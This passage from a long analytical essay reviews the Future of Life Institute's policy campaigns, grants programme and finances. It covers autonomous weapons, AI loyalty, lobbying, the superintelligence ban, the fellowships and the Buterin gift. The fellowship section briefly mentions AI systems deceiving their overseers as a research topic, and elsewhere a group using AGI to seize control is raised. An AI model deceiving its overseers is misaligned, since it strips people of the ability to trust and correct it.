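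The signed article is good evidence that FLI got opponents to agree on something, but they agreed partly because it left the hardest questions open, such as which weapons to exempt and what should happen when the moratorium ended.

Governments have not adopted the moratorium. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where a single country can block a decision. Impatient governments took the issue to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In late 2025 more than 150 countries voted for a resolution urging progress towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The Geneva experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement, and no treaty was in force by the end of that month.

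Most countries now say they want some human control over such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots coalition have also campaigned for this for years, so FLI can claim only part of the credit. Javorsky had hoped that action on these weapons would set a precedent for controlling more powerful AI. So far, the main lesson has been that governments move slowly when the leading military powers object.

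### Whose side an assistant is on

Aguirre wrote *AI Loyalty* with Gaia Dempsey, the law professor Harry Surden and the neuroscientist Peter Reiner. Doctors and lawyers must put their clients' interests first, but Aguirre pointed out that Alexa works for Amazon and that nothing stops Google from sending drivers past an advertiser's shop when two routes are about equally long. He wanted standards under which assistants would resolve such conflicts in the user's favour, or at least disclose them.

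FLI made three proposals based on this idea in its comments to the Commission. A company that uses AI to do the work of a financial adviser or a doctor should owe the customer the same duties a human professional would. Where no such professional duty exists, as with a map service, the company should have to disclose its conflicts of interest. Assessors checking a high-risk system should also consider whether it secretly serves someone other than the user. FLI gave the example of a teaching program that recommends material for reasons unrelated to the student's learning.

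Aguirre thought that loyalty would also make assistants more useful, since people would confide in one they trusted. But loyalty needs limits, much as a lawyer may not help a client commit a crime. Aguirre was glad that Google does not send streams of cars through small neighbourhoods, even though this may slow some drivers down. A very loyal assistant might also help its user cheat or hurt other people.

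Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted a general duty of loyalty for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine and may not use manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but they don't have to put the user's interests first. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act would have required online services to handle personal data loyally, but the US Congress did not pass it.

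Companies have adopted parts of the idea when it suited their business. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them and keep them from influencing answers. Anthropic responded in February by promising to keep advertisements out of Claude because, it said, they would conflict with the user's interests. This fits Aguirre's prediction that loyalty could be a selling point. But either company can change its policy, and users cannot easily check whether an answer favours the company that built the assistant.

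### Ethics washing and the tobacco comparison

In 2019 Tegmark complained of "ethics washing", meaning companies' talk about ethics that helps them avoid binding rules. He added that the people who talked loudest about ethics were often the most dismissive of the risks from human-level AI, and avoided the question of what armies or terrorists might do with obedient machines. Davey took up the complaint in the Future of Life Institute's 2021 episode. He did not want to alienate the big companies, but he hoped for more independent people on ethics boards and for press coverage of how far the companies had infiltrated those boards.

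Tegmark's favourite paper of 2020, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, gave some numbers for the complaint. The brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla wrote it and named it after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. They searched the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for funding from 14 large technology companies. According to *Wired*, they could reach a conclusion about 83 of them, and 48 of those (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar funding. The share was also 58% among 33 researchers in AI ethics, and it rose to 97% when the brothers counted looser ties such as internships and joint appointments.

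These figures show that financial ties were common, but they don't establish Tegmark's claim that the companies used money "to silence criticism". A student fellowship counts as a tie even if it had no effect on the person's later work. The share with ties was also 58% among both ethics researchers and their colleagues, which gives no sign that companies funded ethics researchers more often. The brothers' stronger point was that universities and governments, which ask these researchers for independent advice, should at least know who has paid them.

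The comparison with tobacco fits the technology companies' methods better than their products. Tobacco companies paid scientists to cast doubt on strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas much of the research that technology companies fund is useful and unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. Tegmark partly accepted the difference, saying that the companies were not evil and blaming society for failing to set rules to channel their pursuit of profit.

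Later reports support his worry about lobbying. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, Schyns (2023), writing for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, accused the big technology companies of covertly weakening the AI Act. The group later reported, in *Coded for Privileged Access*, that it had obtained a confidential paper in which Meta called a draft code for general-purpose AI "regulatory overreach". In the United States, more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in a single year, according to figures from the consumer group Public Citizen in Energy Daily. The industry's political network Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million between August and December 2025, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*.

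FLI now tries to expose empty promises by grading companies. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven outside experts judged the safety practices of nine leading developers.

### From winning the race to stopping part of it

Tegmark said in 2019 that the solution was "not to try to stop technology". In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model) for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

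In its October 2025 statement, FLI next called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. FLI repeated the demand in the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which also called for off-switches on AI systems and legal liability for AI companies.

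The declaration came out of a private meeting in New Orleans of about 90 leaders from the left and right, according to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026). FLI backed the associated campaign, Protect What's Human, with $8 million of advertising. The campaign is very different from Brown's small wins, and the FLI donor Vitalik Buterin has criticised the turn to politics.

Tegmark attributed the change to the speed of progress. In a June 2025 interview, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025), he said people were "much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it. Power was therefore winning the wisdom race. When the declaration appeared, he told *TechCrunch* that nobody has to worry about a drug company releasing a harmful new medicine, because the regulator would not allow its release until it was known to be safe. He wanted AI companies to face a similar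 test.

A test of this kind would not stop technology in general. FLI said in the 2023 letter that it did not want to halt all AI development, and most present uses of AI could continue under the ban proposed in 2025. Tegmark supported some prohibitions in 2019. He wanted limits on autonomous weapons and praised Meselson for helping to ban biological weapons.

But he did change his mind about superintelligence. In 2019 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said it could cure diseases and help life spread into space. He wanted people to prepare for that future, but did not propose a ban that would last until they were ready. The ban he now demands covers less technology than a general halt would, but it could last much longer than the six-month pause, because FLI has not said who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. It also depends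 on governments being able to hold back a technology that powerful companies and countries want, an idea he dismissed in 2019. No government had enacted such a ban by late 2026.

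## The grants programme and the money behind it

FLI also paid other people to work on existential risk, but its staff said little about this in the two reviews. In 2019 Perry mentioned reviewing applications and interim reports for grants on AGI safety, and Brown said that FLI's past grants had helped him gain access to people in government. By then FLI had run two rounds of AI safety grants, funded mostly by Elon Musk.

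The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. This round was the first part of a $10 million programme that Musk was paying for, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, presented the programme as the first of its kind. One recipient, AI Impacts, studied when machines might be able to do almost everything people can. The 2018 round gave $2 million and covered only AGI safety.

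### The four aims of 2021

FLI's next programme was much larger. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, announced $25 million in grants over several years, with money from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and from the community around a coin called Shiba Inu. In its full announcement, the Future of Life Institute set four aims:

- reduce existential risk directly, for instance by aligning powerful AI with humanity's interests
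- avoid destroying international collaboration, which nuclear war, engineered pandemics, an arms race in autonomous weapons or media-fuelled nationalism could do
- support collaboration, through institutions and better communication between countries
- create incentives for collaboration, by developing shared visions of a good long-term future

Three of the four aims concern collaboration because FLI believed that humanity would most likely thrive or fail together. The aims are so broad that few of FLI's activities fall outside them. A study of nuclear winter, a news site and a screenwriting prize would all qualify. FLI was more specific about the types of grant. "Shiba Inu Grants" would pay for projects, and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" would pay for people, possibly including school pupils on summer programmes and undergraduate interns.

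### Why FLI paid for students

Perry devoted an episode to the programme in October 2021, speaking first to Tegmark and then to Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan of FLI's grants team. Filan, the host of AXRP, interviewed Aguirre in 2025.

In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) episode, Tegmark complained that almost all spending on AI went into making it more powerful. At universities, though, he thought the main shortage was of professors who wanted to work on AI safety. There were almost none, although Open Philanthropy and others already had plenty of money for them. FLI would therefore pay for PhD students and postdocs, some of whom would become professors and train students of their own. Because a fellow would cost the supervisor nothing, existing professors would also have a reason to take an interest. Tegmark also cited the five-year Packard Fellowship he had won as a young physicist,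 which let him pursue questions that most senior colleagues thought worthless. He said no other funding had done as much for him.

The plan made sense if there was enough time. A student who started a five-year PhD in 2022 would finish in 2027 and, after a three-year postdoc, might not supervise anyone until about 2030. Tegmark said in the episode that most AI researchers expected human-level AI to be decades away. That left time for two or three generations of students, but less than eighteen months later FLI was asking laboratories to pause.

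Tegmark also warned that if people built AGI without solving the technical problems, a small group would very probably use it to take over the world. The fellowships were a poor remedy for that danger, because research on making AI do what its owner wants protects people from a machine that nobody controls but would also help such a group. Tegmark admitted that nobody yet knew how to use the technology to empower everybody, and argued that people had to be able to control it first.

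### The terms and the list of supervisors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered PhD students a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and postdocs $80,000. It also covers tuition for five years and up to $10,000 of research costs, according to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. Filan had no fixed budget for the fellowships and did not expect to run out of money for really good applicants.

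Applicants had to work on "AI existential safety", FLI's name for research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent it. Research on detecting whether an AI system is deceiving its overseers qualifies, but research on preventing self-driving car crashes qualifies only if the student has a coherent plan for applying the results to existential risk.

FLI also published a list of professors willing to supervise this kind of work. Filan said that people in AI generally knew who worked on language processing or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but not who would take on a student interested in human extinction. Professors filled in a form about their interests, and FLI listed those it thought would make good supervisors.

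The list cost little and seems to have worked. One researcher, who later helped FLI review PhD applications, said they had met a collaborator through it. The researcher found most of the applications outstanding but noticed that they came mainly from a handful of universities, and concluded that FLI could fund many more students without lowering its standards. The concentration could also mean that FLI was reaching students at universities where AI safety was already well established, some of whom would have found other funding.

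### What became of the fellows

FLI chose eight PhD students in 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. It also chose four postdocs in the first three years. Six of the fifteen PhD fellows were at the University of California, Berkeley, which already had a well-known centre for AI safety. At $40,000 a year for five years, fifteen stipends come to $3 million. Even if tuition cost another $60,000 a year for each student, the total would be $7.5 million, less than a third of the announced $25 million.

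Three fellows from the first class, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, co-wrote a 2023 survey of the weaknesses of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Zhijing Jin, also from the first class, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where her research group has studied, among other things, whether language models cooperate or take advantage of others in economic games. Jin's career is what Tegmark had hoped for, but she is the only one of the fifteen fellows whom FLI lists as a professor, and most of the others have not had time to become one.

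In 2021 Tegmark told listeners that they could have a well-paid career in AI safety, and he seems to have counted jobs in companies as a good result. FLI has since required fellows to agree to give up half of their pay, including stock, if within two years of the fellowship they join a company that is racing to build AGI and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The money must go to a charity that FLI accepts. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and the rule also covers jobs on their safety teams.

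FLI has this rule because it wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, and the rule does make it costly for a company to hire the people FLI has trained. But the companies have the most advanced AI systems, and somebody has to make those systems safe. The rule may put off able students who want to do that work inside a company.

FLI will not take applications in autumn 2026. It says it is proud of the fellows but wants to reassess the programme, and it has given no date for reopening.

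### The grants promised for 2022

Berman had also promised grants and fellowships in policy and behavioural science. FLI's policy priorities would come first, in early 2022, followed by the grants. Another set of grants would support people who had helped winners of the Future of Life Award or brought them to FLI's attention.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did fund policy work. Its *2022 Annual Report* lists $450,000 for a Berkeley programme that trains graduate students in AI policy. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists another $600,000 for that programme and $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. FLI later added PhD fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China, which fit its aim of supporting collaboration.

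The award led to a different kind of grant from the one Berman had described. In 2022 FLI honoured the scientists who discovered nuclear winter, and it then committed millions of dollars to new research on the effects of nuclear war, such as urban fires and failed harvests. Behavioural science never became a programme of comparable size. FLI's other calls for research proposals in these years were about AI, including ten grants of $15,000 for papers on AI and the UN's development goals, which its *2024 Annual Report* describes. FLI now lists fellowships only for PhD students and postdocs, not for school pupils or undergraduates.

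### A gift larger than anyone planned for

The Shiba Inu coins that Buterin gave to FLI came from an enormous quantity that the coin's creators had sent him unasked. In May 2021 he destroyed most of it and gave some of the rest to charities. The market price of such a coin is a poor guide to how much a charity can raise from a large holding, because heavy selling drives the price down.

FLI received non-cash gifts worth $665.9 million in 2021, according to its tax filing for that year, which the data site Intellispect reproduces. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that FLI lost $123.6 million on sales of assets that year and ended it with net assets of $537.1 million. FLI's total income in 2020 was $482,479.

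By the end of 2022 nearly all of this money had left FLI's own accounts, as its tax filings and financial statements show:

| Year | Contributions received ($ million) | Grants to organisations ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.4 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 4.3 |

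Two items in the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* explain the fall in 2022: $372.7 million in grants to charities and $150.8 million in investment losses. At least half of the grant money went to organisations that FLI's own leaders ran.

The largest known recipient was the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora, a database of charitable funders, lists a $162.6 million grant from FLI to establish it. Lightcone's first tax filing, on the charity data site Siviq, shows that it received exactly that amount from a related organisation in 2022. Its board consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who were also four of FLI's five directors. The Future of Life Foundation, with Aguirre as president, received another $25 million that year, according to the charity database Cause IQ.

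Charities often keep their reserves in a separate foundation, so these transfers are not in themselves suspicious, but they mean that the $372.7 million is not a measure of spending on outside projects. FLI's annual report for 2022 puts spending on FLI's own activities at $4.4 million and describes a selection of five grants worth $3.7 million in total. It does not mention the transfers or name the recipients of the remaining $181 million or so.

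Some of the money has since come back. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, more than 99% of FLI's income. This arrangement also helps to explain why the 2024 annual report gives FLI's income as about $85,000, while FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for that year record $21.1 million in contributions, nearly all of it donated investments. The annual report apparently counts only gifts from outsiders and treats the rest as withdrawals from an endowment. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, so it cannot pay out $45 million a year for long unless its investments have done very well or it has found new money.

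The gift also changed FLI's staffing and pay. In 2021 it had four employees, and Tegmark was unpaid. In 2022 he earned $466,421 and Aguirre $391,144. According to the tax filing on Siviq, FLI had 29 employees by 2024, and independent board members set Aguirre's pay by comparison with non-profits of similar size.

### Which grants fitted the aims

Several of the larger outside grants fit the 2021 aims well. In 2023 FLI approved $1.9 million for FAR AI, which supports safety research that is too large for universities to lead or that companies neglect because it is unprofitable. Another $1.4 million went to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent evaluator METR. The Oxford China Policy Lab got $252,000. In 2022 the Foresight Institute got $1 million for a project on existential hope.

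Other grants are more debatable. FLI's biggest grant to a working project in 2021 was $3.25 million for the Improve the News Foundation, which ran the news site that Tegmark had founded. FLI had listed media bias among the threats to collaboration, so the grant was within its aims, but it went to the president's own project and exceeded the combined stipends of all fifteen PhD fellows. In 2022, FLI gave $1.1 million to Wise Ancestors, which sequences and stores the genomes of threatened species. This may be valuable conservation work, but it has little to do with preventing human extinction. Aguirre was on the group's board by 2025.

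### Buterin's complaint

In March 2026 Buterin said that he had expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million from the coins, and that FLI had turned to cultural and political action.

On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Aguirre directs, calls Buterin's gift "unconditional" and says that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI presents the gift as a guarantee of its independence and says it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build AGI. That exclusion now covers Musk's companies, although Musk paid for FLI's first grants.

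Buterin can be disappointed even if he never had any right to direct the money. An endowment frees FLI from donor pressure, but it also means that no outside donor can restrain it by withholding support, so the directors have to check themselves.

The $25 million programme of 2021 was at the top of the range Buterin had expected. By the end of that year FLI had more than twenty times that amount, and the four aims covered only a small part of the money.

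The accounts partly support his description of what happened next. FLI spent about $1 million on marketing and communications in 2023, $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. Grants to other charities were still much larger, at 58% of all spending in 2025, but some grants also pay for political work. In 2024, for instance, FLI approved $250,000 for Encode, a group of young people who lobby for AI regulation.

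However, FLI was already doing political work in 2021. That year it named policy as one of three subjects for its academic grants and gave the Future Society, a non-profit, $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. A campaign to ban superintelligence can also count as reducing existential risk directly. But the announcement was mainly about research, education and training, and a donor who read it would not have expected mass advertising.

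In 2026 FLI paid for the Protect What's Human advertisements and stopped taking new fellows. It can reasonably argue that circumstances changed. If dangerous AI may arrive before today's students become professors, money spent on changing the law quickly could do more good than another class of fellows. Spending on advertisements is riskier, though, because outsiders can follow a fellow's papers and jobs but will struggle to tell whether an advertisement made a law more likely.
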